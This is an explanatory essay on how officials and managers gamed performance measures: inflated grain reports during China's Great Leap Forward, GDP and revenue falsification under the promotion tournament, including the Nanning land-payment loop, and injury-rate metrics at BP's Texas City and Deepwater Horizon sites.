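By 1958 officials had good reason to think caution was dangerous. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, describe how Mao made two senior colleagues confess that they had been wrong to want slower industrialisation. The cautious leader of Henan province lost his post, while an enthusiastic supporter of Mao rose to the party's Politburo.

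The contest to claim the highest yields began on 8 June 1958, when a commune in Henan reported a wheat yield of 2,015 jin per mu, or about 15 tons per hectare. Within three days someone had claimed 2,394, and by late September the highest claim was 8,585. Claims for rice rose even faster, from 3,275 jin per mu in July to 60,437 in early September, or about 450 tons per hectare. People called these records "sputniks", after the satellite the Soviet Union had launched the year before.

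The exaggeration spread from single fields to provincial totals. Fan and colleagues compare what 22 provinces reported for 1958 with later figures and find that all of them overstated their harvests. Shandong reported about four times the true figure and Sichuan double, while Jilin overstated by only 13 per cent. China's leaders knew that some of this was false. In November 1958 the vice-premier for agriculture allowed for exaggeration, estimated the national harvest at 425 million tons and guaranteed at least 375 million, but the true figure was about 200 million. Nove's argument about Soviet statistics assumed that managers cheated at a steady rate, but here the rate differed so much between provinces that no single discount could have corrected all their reports.

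### From harvest claims to quotas

*Stalinism, Famine, and Chinese Peasants* (Bernstein, 1984) compares the harvest figures that the leaders believed with those that officials later verified. The last column gives the share of the verified harvest that left the farms, mostly through state procurement.

| Year | Harvest as believed (million tons) | Harvest as later revised (million tons) | Share procured |
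|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | – | 195 | 28.4% |
| 1958 | 375 | 200 | 31.2% |
| 1959 | 270 | 170 | 45.4% |
| 1960 | 185–250 | 143.5 | 39.1% |

Bernstein inferred the range for 1960 from a remark by the premier, Zhou Enlai, that the harvest was better than in 1957 but worse than in 1958 and 1959. The shares include grain that the state sold back to villages that were short of food. After subtracting these resales, Meng and colleagues put the share in the 19 provinces they studied at 15 per cent in 1957, 19 per cent in 1958, 24 per cent in 1959 and 19 per cent in 1960.

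The 1959 row shows how a false harvest figure can make a ruinous quota look normal. The state and other buyers took about 77 million tons. If the harvest had really been 270 million tons, that would have been 28.6 per cent of it, almost exactly the share taken in 1957, and the villages would have kept 193 million tons. They actually kept 93 million before resales, compared with about 140 million in 1957.

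Rules that had protected the villages were also weakening. A 1955 policy allowed the state to take at most 40 per cent of the additional output from a good harvest when it needed extra grain for disaster areas. In October 1957 the government waived this limit for "special cases", which then became frequent. From the spring of 1958, new contracts counted the planned increase in production as part of a farm's surplus, so a pledge could raise a quota before anyone had harvested the grain.

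Planning figures from one county in Henan show why officials thought the new quotas were generous. The county produced 217 million catties of grain in 1957 (a catty, or jin, is half a kilogram) and sold 33 million to the state. For 1958 it expected to produce 2,217 million and planned to sell 66 million. Under this plan, the state's share would fall from 15 per cent to 3 per cent. If the harvest had stayed at its 1957 level, the share would have doubled to 30 per cent.

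The false harvest reports also influenced other decisions. The leaders believed they had solved the grain problem and allowed the urban population to grow from 99 million in 1957 to 130 million in 1961, and the state had to feed the newcomers. According to Fan and colleagues, China exported 4.16 million tons of grain in 1959, more than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s. Mao also proposed resting some of the land, and the area sown with grain fell by about 10 per cent that year.

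These decisions helped shrink the next harvest. Li and Yang, in *The Great Leap Forward*, attribute 61 per cent of the fall in grain output to government policy, mainly diverting resources to industry and procuring so much grain that peasants were too hungry to work well. That estimate does not cover the deaths or isolate the effect of false reports. Li and Yang trace the policies to the government's wishful belief in collective farming, which the reports encouraged but did not create.

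### Hunger in the villages

In the autumn of 1959, officials competed to deliver grain quickly as well as to exceed their quotas. Three provinces finished in 15 to 20 days, which left little time to check the real harvest. When a village could not deliver, its superiors often suspected the peasants of hiding grain. The suspicion was reasonable, because many were. Mao said in early 1959 that production teams almost everywhere concealed part of their output, in secret cellars guarded by sentries. Officials therefore found it hard to tell a village that had no grain from one that had hidden it.

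Many villages ran out of food early in 1960, and deaths peaked that spring. Official figures put the national death rate at 10.8 per thousand in 1957 and 25.4 in 1960. Bernstein blames exaggerated reports for the excessive procurement, but says that nobody can specify how much of the famine resulted from procurement, because natural disasters and mismanagement had also cut the harvest.

### Ambition and excess procurement

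Some provinces took far more grain than others. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) attributes the difference to the career prospects of provincial leaders. *Displays of Loyalty* (Farley, 2011) outlines the party ranks behind this argument. The Politburo, with about 20 members, ranked highest, followed by the full members and then the alternate members of the Central Committee. Veterans of the revolution held most Politburo seats, so a full member had little hope of rising further. An alternate member could still hope for full membership, which brought much greater status and privileges.

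Kung and Chen compared procurement in provinces whose leaders held these two ranks. They reported that the excess procurement ratio was about 3 per cent higher under alternate members, which corresponded to about 1.11 more deaths per thousand people. They calculated that political rank alone could explain 16.83 per cent of the excess death rate.

Provinces led by alternate members may have differed from the rest in other ways. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) tries to address this by comparing leaders ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership, who should have been alike in most other respects. The gap in procurement between them was three times the average gap. But China had only about two dozen provinces, so few leaders can have been close to the line.

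The original finding is now in serious doubt. In 2014, the same year as Kung's follow-up, Dali Yang, Huayu Xu and Ran Tao published *A Tragedy of the Nomenklatura?*, which disputes that promotion incentives explain the pattern. In 2023, the American Political Science Review, which had published Kung and Chen's article, issued an *Expression of Concern* about it. The editors wrote that the article may contain errors, including wrongly compiled or calculated indicators, that make its core findings "unreliable", and referred readers to both 2014 articles for details. According to the journal, the original data are no longer available, so nobody can simply rerun the analysis.

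The figure of 16.83 per cent therefore deserves little weight. Even if it were correct, it would not measure the effect of false reporting, because an ambitious leader could take more grain without exaggerating the harvest. Given the doubts about the article, it is also unclear whether officials exaggerated out of ambition, fear or real enthusiasm.

### Enough food on average

Meng and colleagues calculate that, after procurement, the countryside in their 19 provinces still had about 2,329 calories per person per day from the 1959 harvest. They estimate that people needed 1,871 for heavy work and healthy child development, and only 804 to stay alive. Official statistics may be too optimistic, but procurement would have had to be about three times the recorded rate to push the average below 804 calories. So the famine must have depended on very unequal food supplies within the countryside.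 Death rates were higher in provinces that produced more grain per head, unlike in normal years.

"The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959–1961" attributes the famine to grain quotas that the government fixed in advance, based on harvests two or more years old, and that took a larger share from more productive places. Its example has two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of grain to survive. In a normal year region A produces 250 tons and region B 170. One year in five, both harvests fall by a fifth, to 200 and 136. The government sets its quotas to give each region and the city an equal amount on average, so it takes 106 tons from A and 29 from B every year. In a bad year A keeps 94 tons and B keeps 107. The two regions together have just enough food, but people in A, the more fertile one, starve.

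To test this, they used output from two years before and earlier growth rates to estimate the harvest planners would have expected in each province, then subtracted the actual harvest. Deaths rose where the harvest fell well short of expectations. They calculate that inflexible procurement accounts for 32 to 43 per cent of famine deaths, depending on what else they control for. This rough estimate includes the effect of sending relief too late as well as taking too much grain. It leaves more than half of the deaths to other causes, such as the policies of the Leap.

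This mechanism can operate without anyone lying, because an accurate report that arrives two years late can produce the same result. Meng and colleagues regard exaggeration as a complementary cause, since it would have raised the expected harvest further, but they do not separately estimate how much it contributed.

Fan and colleagues reply that false reports caused much of the rigidity, because the system could respond to bad harvests when the central government knew about them. After the floods of 1954, for example, procurement in Hubei province fell from 1.95 to 1.5 million tons, and the province received 0.45 million tons from elsewhere. In every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960, provinces with falling harvests tended to face lower procurement. Meng and colleagues note that relief in 1954 was not in proportion to local losses, so the system was never very precise. But a permanent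 delay in gathering information cannot easily explain why procurement stopped responding only in 1959 and 1960. The most likely explanation is that the system was already slow and false reports made it much slower. Neither study estimates how many more people would have survived if officials had reported honestly.

### Why correction came late

In 1959 the leadership had a chance to correct its mistake. Officials checked the 1958 harvest after April and cut the figure from 375 to 250 million tons, which was still too high. Mao criticised communes for taking too much from the peasants, and early in a party conference at Lushan that summer he suggested restoring the limits on procurement. Then the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, sent him a long letter criticising the Leap and its false reports. Mao treated this as an attack, purged Peng and started a new campaign against "rightists". The limits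 were not restored, and procurement reached its highest share of the harvest that autumn.

After Lushan, officials who reported a shortfall or asked for food risked being branded rightists. Bernstein cites an interview with a Chinese scholar about Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan. Village leaders there reported their harvests truthfully until their superiors pressed them to exaggerate. When food ran out they asked for help, and the prefecture labelled them rightists. Its party secretary then blocked the road and the railway so nobody could leave. News reached Beijing only after a soldier on home leave walked out through the fields. At least a million people had died there by April 1960, according to Fan and colleagues, but Mao did not hear of it until October.

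Officials also risked punishment for admitting to a famine. After people starved in three counties of Guangxi in 1956 and 1957, the central government dismissed the region's first secretary and penalised eight other officials. The punishments were meant to make officials protect the people in their care, but they also gave officials a reason to hide deaths.

Beijing had no reliable way to check the reports. The state had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal a shortage, and newspapers printed only successes. Local officials staged what inspectors saw, sometimes with fake mounds of grain. Provincial statisticians worked under the leaders whose results they recorded. The head of the national statistics bureau advised them to report whatever figures pleased those leaders and to keep the true ones in case Beijing later asked for them.

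Fan and colleagues trace where grain went to infer what each level of government knew. In 1959, provincial officials were already selling more grain back to villages in the worst-hit provinces, but the central government did not shift its grain transfers in favour of those provinces until 1961. This suggests that the provinces knew about the famine well before the central government did, although central leaders could have known and had other priorities. Fan and colleagues think that unlikely, because the leaders cut the area sown with grain, which they would hardly have done if they had known of a famine. The central government was partly to blame for its ignorance, since Mao had punished the people who tried to correct him.

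In late 1960 Mao sent colleagues to investigate the provinces and asked his bodyguards to report on their home villages. Large-scale relief began in 1961. Grain imports rose from 66,000 tons in 1960 to 5.8 million, and the government lowered quotas and sent about 10 million people from the towns back to the villages. By 1965 it was taking only about 10 per cent of the harvest. The procurement system had otherwise changed little, but villagers now kept enough grain to survive a much larger error in the figures.

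## GDP growth and the promotion of Chinese officials

After Mao's death in 1976, China's leaders gradually let markets replace much of the central plan, but the party still appointed the leaders of provinces, cities and counties instead of letting people elect them. It needed a way to tell who was governing well, and it came to rely heavily on the growth of gross domestic product (GDP), a figure that local officials helped to produce.

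### What GDP counts

GDP is the market value of all final goods and services that a country or region produces in a year. Statisticians can calculate it by adding up each producer's value added, which is its sales minus what it bought from other producers. This avoids counting steel once at the mill and again in a car. They can also add spending on consumption and investment to net exports (exports minus imports). In principle the two methods give the same total.

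GDP excludes unpaid care, leisure and clean air, and it does not reflect who receives the income. A chemical plant that poisons a river adds to GDP, and so does the firm that later cleans the river. Investment is counted at cost, so an unused bridge adds as much as a busy one that cost the same. Simon Kuznets, the economist who prepared the first official estimates of American national income, warned Congress in 1934 that such figures were a poor guide to a nation's welfare.

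Kuznets's complaint that national income is a poor measure of welfare would hold even if nobody's career depended on GDP. Gaming is a separate problem, since officials could falsify even a perfect measure of welfare if they compiled it themselves and their superiors judged them by it. In practice each problem makes the other worse, because an official chasing GDP can safely neglect whatever it omits.

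### The promotion tournament

Economists call the Chinese system a promotion tournament. Wei Xiong describes it in a comment published with *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, by Hsieh, Song and colleagues (2019). Regional governments carry out more than 70 per cent of public spending and are responsible for roads, airports and other infrastructure, so their leaders can do much to raise output. The central government compares officials of the same rank across regions and promotes those whose economies do best. Because officials are judged against one another, a boom that lifts every province equally doesn't help any official's career, and an official can lose out when a rival reports false growth.

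In Xiong's model, the tournament counters local governments' tendency to build too little infrastructure. The central government cannot tell whether a province's output is high because its governor is able or because of heavy investment, so every governor invests to look able. The same pressure leads governors to borrow against future revenue and overstate output.

In the model, a province that overstates its GDP loses revenue, because the tax it passes on to the central government depends on the GDP it reports. Suppose a province collects tax equal to 20 per cent of its true GDP and owes the central government 10 per cent of its reported GDP. If its true GDP is 100, it keeps 10 by reporting honestly but only 9 by reporting 110. The governors who care most about promotion are the most willing to give up this revenue.

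The best-known evidence that growth helps Chinese officials win promotion comes from Li and Zhou's *Political turnover and economic performance* (2005), which followed the careers of top provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995. Leaders whose provinces performed better economically were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Average performance over a leader's whole tenure mattered more than performance in a single year, which should have reduced the reward for faking one year's figures.

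In *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012), however, Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu estimated how members of the party's Central Committee ranked at successive congresses and found no evidence that provincial leaders had gained higher rank by delivering strong growth. Factional ties to top leaders, education and success in collecting revenue did affect rank.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different rewards. Good growth could help governors keep their posts or move up one step without bringing them closer to the top of the party. Growth may also matter more for mayors and county leaders, whom the top leaders do not know personally. Whether growth caused promotions is uncertain even for the period Li and Zhou studied, since well-connected officials may have received the provinces with the best prospects.

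Gaming requires only that officials believe the numbers matter, and the party's written rules gave them good reason to believe it. Under regulations from 1998, evaluators had to consider the speed, efficiency and potential of economic development, the growth of fiscal revenue, and improvements in living standards.

### Two sets of accounts

Until 2020 China calculated local and national GDP separately. The local statistical bureaus were formally branches of the National Bureau of Statistics in Beijing, but local governments funded them and promoted their staff. The national bureau knew that this encouraged exaggeration, so it produced its own national figure by combining the local survey data with censuses, customs records and other sources.

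Hsieh and colleagues compared the provinces' combined GDP with the national figure. In the mid-1990s the combined figure was 4 to 6 per cent lower. It overtook the national figure after 2003, and from 2006 it was about 5 per cent higher. Almost all of the excess was in industrial output. They suggest that the 1998 regulations may have caused the change by intensifying competition between regions. The timing fits only roughly, and Li and Zhou's results imply that growth already helped officials' careers when the provinces' combined GDP was still below the national figure.

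On the spending side, the exaggeration was in investment. By 2016 the provinces' combined investment exceeded the national figure by about 13 per cent of GDP. This left local bureaus with more recorded spending than output, so they balanced the accounts by recording the difference as goods brought in from elsewhere. As a result, the provinces' combined net exports were about 8 per cent of GDP lower than the national figure, which is based on customs records. There was almost no gap in consumption, which statisticians estimate from household surveys.

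The exaggeration was greater at lower levels of government. Ni and Jiang (2024), in *Career Incentives and GDP Falsification*, calculate that average annual growth between 1999 and 2016 was 11.73 per cent as reported by the cities, 11.06 per cent as reported by the provinces and 9.33 per cent as reported by the national bureau. Over 18 years, output would grow more than sevenfold at the cities' rate and about fivefold at the national rate.

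Henglan, a locality in Guangdong province, reported industrial output of 8.51 billion yuan for 2012, but an audit by the national bureau found only 2.22 billion.

### Looking for false growth

Comparing local and national totals shows that something is wrong with the accounts, but not that officials falsified them to advance their careers. Wallace (2014), in *Juking the Stats?*, looked for false growth at the times when it would help officials most. The test compares GDP growth with growth in electricity use, because factories, shops and homes all need electricity and the figures attract much less political attention than GDP. According to a 2007 American diplomatic cable, Li Keqiang, who later became premier, called GDP figures "man-made" and said that he judged the economy of Liaoning, a north-eastern province, by its electricity use, rail freight and bank lending.

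Wallace subtracted electricity consumption growth from GDP growth for 30 provinces from 2000 to 2009. The difference was about one percentage point larger in years when a province changed its governor or party secretary. In quarterly data, the effect was 1 to 1.5 points. A real burst of activity in services could have produced the same pattern, because services use little electricity, but the result held when Wallace controlled for the size of the service sector and for growth in construction. The test measures only the extra exaggeration in years of turnover, so it would miss a province that overstated its growth by the same amount every year.

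Local governments announce a growth target each year, and Ni and Jiang report a study by Lyu and colleagues of how often they hit it. At city level, results that just met or beat the target were about five times as common as results that just missed it, and at provincial level about four times. This bunching, known as the threshold effect, does not alone prove that officials falsified anything, because some may have reached the target through a real burst of spending late in the year.

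Zhou and Zeng compared Chinese mayors who were still eligible for promotion with those who had passed the age limit. Reported GDP was 2 to 3 per cent higher under the eligible mayors, but the growth of night-time light, as recorded by satellites, was only 0.5 per cent higher. The eligible mayors seem to have increased output slightly and exaggerated the increase in their reports.

In Ni and Jiang's model, an official competes with a rival for promotion and can raise reported growth by working harder or by falsifying the figures. If officials differed only in how many years they had left, younger ones would do more of both, since they could enjoy a promotion for longer. In data from 287 cities, younger leaders delivered more real growth but falsified less. Ni and Jiang explain this by supposing that younger leaders find real growth easier to achieve and so have less need to lie. They added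 this assumption because the simpler model did not fit the data, and the evidence for it is still indirect.

Overstating growth also creates a problem for an official's successor. Suppose a province's true GDP is 100, its governor reports 110, and the economy then grows by 8 per cent. A new governor who reports the true figure of 108 will seem to have caused a recession. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) estimates from satellite data on 292 cities that local governments overstated growth by an average of 2.3 percentage points a year between 2011 and 2019. Over eight years, this would make the level of GDP about 20 per cent too high.

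A few provinces corrected their figures all at once. In 2017 Liaoning's governor admitted that the province's local governments had falsified fiscal data from 2011 to 2014 and that other economic statistics were inaccurate. Liaoning's revised GDP for 2016 was about 22 per cent below the previous year's official figure, and a year later Inner Mongolia's fell by about 11 per cent. But these admissions also need checking. Xiong points out that they usually came after the previous leaders had lost their posts in corruption cases, and that a province that looked poorer could ask Beijing for larger subsidies. Hsieh and colleagues estimate that Liaoning had overstated its GDP by only about 9 per cent in 2015, and Inner Mongolia by about 15 per cent.

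### Was national growth overstated?

The national bureau could in principle have removed all the local exaggeration from its own figure. To test this, Hsieh and colleagues used revenue from value-added tax, which China charged on nearly all industrial output. Local governments had little reason to inflate this revenue, since most of it went to the centre, and the tax authorities used a computer network to check each firm's invoices against those of its suppliers and customers. If the tax rate and its enforcement are stable, revenue should grow at the same pace as industrial output.

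Until 2007 tax revenue from industry grew faster than official industrial output, probably because enforcement was improving. But from 2009 to 2016 it grew by about 5.3 per cent a year, 3.4 percentage points less than official industrial output. Industry makes up roughly a third of the economy, so correcting industrial output alone lowers estimated overall growth by about 1.1 points a year. Hsieh and colleagues then made similar corrections to trade and construction.

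In a second method, they used official data from before 2008, which they considered accurate, to estimate how industrial output was related to indicators such as electricity use, rail freight and foreign trade. They then used that relationship to predict later output. The table gives average growth before adjusting for inflation.

| Estimate | Annual growth, 2010–16 |
|---|---|
| Official figure | 11.50% |
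| Tax data, correcting industry | 10.37% |
| Tax data, also correcting wholesale and retail trade | 9.96% |
| Tax data, also correcting construction | 9.65% |
| Prediction from electricity, freight and trade | 10.88% |

Their main result is the gap of about 1.8 points between the first row and the fourth. The economist David Dollar, in another comment published with the study, thinks this is too high. China changed its tax exemptions for exporters around the time of the 2008 financial crisis, so revenue could have slowed without output slowing. Almost all the disagreement between the two methods comes from 2010 and 2011, when the tax method suggests that official growth was 3.3 points too high and the other method suggests 0.4 points too low. For 2012 to 2016 they nearly agree, with overstatements of 1.3 and 1.0 points. Dollar concludes that the robust finding is an overstatement of about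 one point a year, which seems the safest figure to use.

Several other studies, four of which Ni and Jiang summarise, found no overstatement at national level. Mehrotra and Pääkkönen combined 83 economic indicators and found that the result moved closely with official GDP. Holz examined the statistics in several ways and found no compelling evidence of falsification. Nakamura and colleagues estimated growth from the way households divide their spending, which changes as people become richer. They concluded that the official figures were too smooth but not systematically too high. Clark and colleagues used night lights and found that true growth between 2003 and 2012 was considerably higher than reported.

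Most of this evidence is compatible with that of Hsieh and colleagues, who found that the national bureau's corrections were roughly accurate until 2007 or 2008 but then did not keep pace as local exaggeration grew. The evidence still conflicts for the years around the financial crisis. Wallace shows that electricity production at the start of 2009 was about 10 per cent lower than a year earlier, while reported GDP growth had slowed only to 6.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2008. Smoothing would explain this better than constant exaggeration, since a bureau that hides a slump may also hide part of the recovery.

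The national bureau had its own reasons to avoid confrontation, and it never published its corrected figures for individual provinces. The bureau's head ranked well below the party secretaries of the most important provinces and cities, some of whom sat in the Politburo. Xiong adds that the bureau may have been reluctant to report growth far below the central government's announced target.

Other authoritarian states have this problem too. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares reported GDP with night lights in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. The same increase in light went with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies, even after allowing for many differences between countries. The difference was greater where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced weaker constraints. Martinez estimates that autocracies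 overstate annual growth by about 35 per cent, so true growth of 2 per cent would be reported as 2.7 per cent.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, tested whether this result depends on a small part of the data. Removing a carefully chosen 2.8 per cent of the observations would reverse it, but they proved that removing 0.7 per cent or less could not. The result therefore does not depend on a handful of odd cases, though it does depend on a fairly small group of observations. The 35 per cent figure is an average across many regimes, and applying it to China's growth rate would be a mistake.

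### Roads, chemical plants and debt

Officials can raise GDP without falsifying figures by borrowing money to build something, which increases output immediately whether or not anyone needs the result. Officials formally serve five-year terms, but Wallace notes that county leaders stay for only about three years on average. A leader can therefore take credit for the construction and leave a successor to repay the loan. Xiong finds that in 2015 the provinces that overstated GDP most also tended to have more debt relative to GDP. The same career pressure may cause both, although a weak economy could also lead provincial officials to borrow and exaggerate.

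Much of the borrowing went through companies that local governments set up to keep the debt out of their own accounts. *China Names and Shames Local Officials Over Hidden Debt Violations* (Cheng, 2026) reports that this hidden debt fell from 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023 to 6.5 trillion two years later. By then, reducing the debt had also become a target, and some officials gamed it. A transport bureau in the city of Yinchuan gave a bridge company 2.958 billion yuan to pay off debts. The company repaid only 1.16 billion and spent most of the rest on running costs, but the whole sum was reported as resolved debt. Such cases do not show how much of the national reduction was false.

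Pollution is the clearest example of effort diversion, because GDP includes a factory's output but not its waste. In *Sacrificing environment for economic growth, official draws scrutiny* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that the party's discipline commission had accused Wang Chengbing, a former party chief of Jinxi county in Jiangxi province, of bringing heavily polluting chemical firms into an industrial park for quick growth. Wang allegedly pressed the environmental authorities to give light penalties to firms that exceeded pollution limits, and several firms kept operating illegally despite repeated complaints from residents.

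Despite these problems, China's economy grew a great deal. If the national growth rate were two percentage points lower in every year from 1999 to 2016, a larger correction than the evidence supports, output would still have more than tripled. Most of the growth was real, unlike the extra grain that officials claimed during the Great Leap. At the Brookings Institution discussion of the study, Hsieh said that a finding of no growth would have contradicted the obvious.

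It is much less clear how much of this growth the tournament caused. Xiong believes it stimulated growth greatly, and Li and Zhou interpret their results as evidence that the party used promotion to achieve economic success. But China also opened to foreign trade and allowed private firms to expand, and no one can observe China without the tournament. If Shih and colleagues are right that growth did not bring higher party rank, incentives at the top explain less of the growth. The tournament was probably most useful while the country was short of roads, power stations and factories, because almost any competent project then raised GDP and also served the goal behind it. As those shortages eased, officials could more easily raise GDP with projects of little value.

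### Changes to evaluation and accounting

China's leaders have tried to reduce both the motive and the opportunity to cheat. In 2012 the National Bureau of Statistics began collecting data directly from larger firms through an online system, which should have bypassed local statisticians. But local governments could still influence what the firms entered, and the false output figures at Henglan date from the same year.

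In December 2013 the party's personnel department instructed evaluators not to judge officials by GDP growth alone and to give more weight to debt and environmental damage. It also dropped GDP from the assessment of some poor counties and ecologically fragile areas. This widened the set of measured tasks, a remedy that follows from the two-task model, but it also gave officials more numbers to manipulate. Wang and colleagues note that local governments falsify pollution data as well as GDP.

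China's National Bureau of Statistics took over the calculation of provincial GDP in 2020, so a governor can no longer simply overrule the province's own statisticians. But the change also removed a useful warning sign, a gap between the national total and the sum of the provincial figures. Because one office now produces both, they will match even if firms and local officials have supplied false data.

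Publicity had mixed effects on how much cities overstated their growth. From 2011 the central government required cities to publish information, including GDP, on social media. Wang and colleagues find that when a city began to use the messaging platform WeChat, its overstatement of growth fell by about half a point on average, though this estimate is only weakly significant. Overstatement fell in cities where residents often sued the government or commented on its message boards, but rose where they rarely did. Posts with specific figures were associated with less overstatement, and promotional posts with more. Publishing a number seems to reduce overstatement only where some people are willing and able to challenge it.

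### The 2026 campaign and the Nanning case

In late February 2026 the party began a campaign, due to run until July, to teach officials a "correct" view of good performance. Xinhua describes the principle as judging officials by improvements in people's well-being and by lasting results, even if these are not yet visible. The discipline commission publicly named officials who had got this wrong, including Wang Chengbing.

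An official notice, published on 28 June by the state broadcaster's 央视新闻 (CCTV News) in *中央通报政绩观偏差问题，3地被点名* (2026), described a case in Nanning, the capital of the Guangxi region in southern China. In earlier years the city had given 15 plots of land, free of charge, to three companies it owned, and the companies had already used them for infrastructure and other public projects. In 2024 officials altered the original allocation documents, replacing the price of zero with amounts ranging from 840,000 to 500 million yuan.

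The companies then paid these prices out of their own funds. The city's finance department recorded the payments as revenue and returned the money to the companies, labelled as compensation for acquiring land. The companies could then pay again. For one plot, the money went round as many as 18 times. If a company started with 100 million yuan, 18 rounds would create 1.8 billion yuan of recorded revenue, but the company would still have its 100 million and the city would have gained nothing. In this way Nanning added 2.83 billion yuan of false revenue to its 2024 accounts, about US$416 million according to *Just how far are China's local officials going* (Wei, 2026).

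The indicator was fiscal revenue, not GDP, and the circulating payments bought no new goods or services that could have counted as output. But the 1998 regulations had listed revenue growth alongside economic development, and Liaoning's officials had falsified revenue more than a decade before Nanning's did. The fraud also resembles the Ukrainian potato certificates of 1960, in which farms and a procurement office recorded a trade in nonexistent potatoes. Nanning's officials had an easier task because the city owned the companies on the other side of the transaction.

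The same notice described a landscape project in Jiuquan, in the north-western province of Gansu. Officials there obtained 55.95 million yuan from a national bond programme for drainage by presenting a park's footpaths as maintenance roads and its ornamental water supply as pollution control. They spent 38.16 million yuan of the money on features such as planted islands and viewing platforms, which seriously obstructed floodwater. Unlike Nanning's revenue, these structures were real, and GDP would count their construction cost as investment.

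On 3 July Guangxi's party leaders met to discuss Nanning. Luo (罗, 2026) reports in *广西召开书记专题会议* that they promised to punish those responsible and ordered checks on the region's other cities. The discipline authorities chose which cases to publicise, so the notices cannot show how common such frauds are or whether the campaign has reduced them.

If superiors stop relying on figures under the new standard, officials have less to gain by faking them. But superiors must then judge whose work will bring lasting benefits that nobody can yet see. This gives their personal judgement more weight and leaves more room for the factional ties that Shih and colleagues found to matter at the top of the party.

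## Injury rates in the oil industry and infection counts under zero-Covid

Nanning's officials had to invent the revenue they reported, but safety targets can do damage even when the figures are mostly true. An oil company with a low injury rate can wrongly conclude that its explosion risk is also low, when the rate mainly measures falls and cuts. A government that tries to keep infections at zero is tracking a real danger, but its officials may neglect all others.

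### Counting injuries

American employers must record a work injury if it leads to time off, lighter duties, a transfer to another job, loss of consciousness or medical treatment beyond first aid. Deaths usually count too, although some versions of the measure leave them out. The total recordable incident rate (TRIR) is

TRIR = recordable cases × 200,000 / hours worked.

The total recordable incident rate (TRIR) is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is roughly the number per 100 full-time workers, since each works about 2,000 hours a year. The lost-time injury rate is calculated the same way but counts only injuries that keep someone off work for at least a day. Suppose a refinery with 1,000 full-time workers has eight recordable injuries in a year, and two of the injured miss work. Its TRIR is 8 × 200,000 / 2,000,000 = 0.8, and its lost-time rate is 0.2.

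Most recordable injuries come from accidents such as slips, trips and falling objects. Engineers distinguish personal safety, which means preventing such injuries, from process safety, which means keeping flammable, toxic or pressurised material inside the pipes and tanks. Gloves, handrails and careful habits prevent cuts and falls, while sound pipes, working alarms and tested relief valves prevent explosions. Neglecting process safety can also take longer to cause injuries. A site that stops enforcing the use of gloves will soon see more hand injuries, but a pipe can corrode for years without hurting anyone.

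The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, lists several disasters at plants with good injury records in *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). A Phillips chemical plant had gone several million working hours without a lost-time injury before explosions killed 23 workers in 1989. In 2010, a Tesoro refinery in Washington state won a national safety award a few weeks before an explosion there killed seven people. These cases show that a plant with a low injury rate can still have a major explosion, but because the list includes only plants that had serious accidents, it cannot show that a low rate makes an explosion more likely.

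### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, contract workers at BP's refinery in Texas City returned to their trailers from a lunch celebrating an excellent injury record, according to Insurance Journal (2012). Operators restarting a nearby processing unit after maintenance had pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower's gauge showed the level falling, and a high-level alarm failed to sound. The liquid overflowed, escaped through a disposal stack built to a 1950s design and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded. The blast killed 15 people in and around the trailers and injured 180 others.

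The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reports that in July 2004 the site's managers told BP's head of refining that their recordable injury rate was the "best ever". Six days before the explosion, the refinery's leader wrote to supervisors that safety performance in 2005 had started so well that it might be the best ever. Yet three people had died at the site in 2004, two of them when hot water and steam escaped from a pipe.

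Other figures were getting worse. Between 2002 and 2004, leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 to 607 a year. Maintenance spending had fallen by 41 per cent during the 1990s, and a study in 2002 had warned of a possible major accident. In more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range. Operators had not reported these deviations, and managers had not looked for them in the computer records.

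BP's bonus scheme at the refinery weighted cost at 50 per cent and safety at 10 per cent. In 2003 and 2004 its only safety measure was the recordable injury rate, which excluded deaths. Until 2003 the formula had also included the share of process-safety tasks that the site completed on time, such as repairs recommended after an audit. That share fell from 95 per cent in 2002 to 79 per cent in 2004, and the refinery's process safety manager linked the fall to the measure's removal from the bonus. The two-task model would predict such a fall, although budget cuts could also have caused it.

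The injury rate also influenced decisions higher up. BP's senior refining managers considered intervening at Texas City, but the company's head of refinery safety told investigators that they held back because injury rates had improved. They also had a consultants' survey of 1,080 employees from late 2004, which reported an exceptional fear of catastrophe. Workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts" and too little concerned about major accidents. The consultants heard that managers could postpone maintenance with little risk to themselves, because the consequences might come under a successor, while an injury counted against them at once.

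BP also appointed an outside panel, led by former secretary of state James Baker, to examine its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had reduced personal injuries but had mistaken this improvement for evidence of acceptable process safety, a criticism reported in CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*.

The injury rate was probably not the main cause of the disaster, because BP wanted to cut costs and would have had reason to do so under any safety measure. But by relying on the rate, managers could cut maintenance while believing that the refinery was becoming safer. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, made a similar mistake. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that OSHA concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates and so paid less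 attention to rare catastrophes.

### Deepwater Horizon

Five years later BP was drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico from the Deepwater Horizon, a rig it had hired from the drilling company Transocean. On 20 April 2010 oil and gas surged up the well and exploded, killing 11 people. Four managers from the two companies were on board. They had come partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury, according to *February Is For Remembrance*, a NASA safety message to staff.

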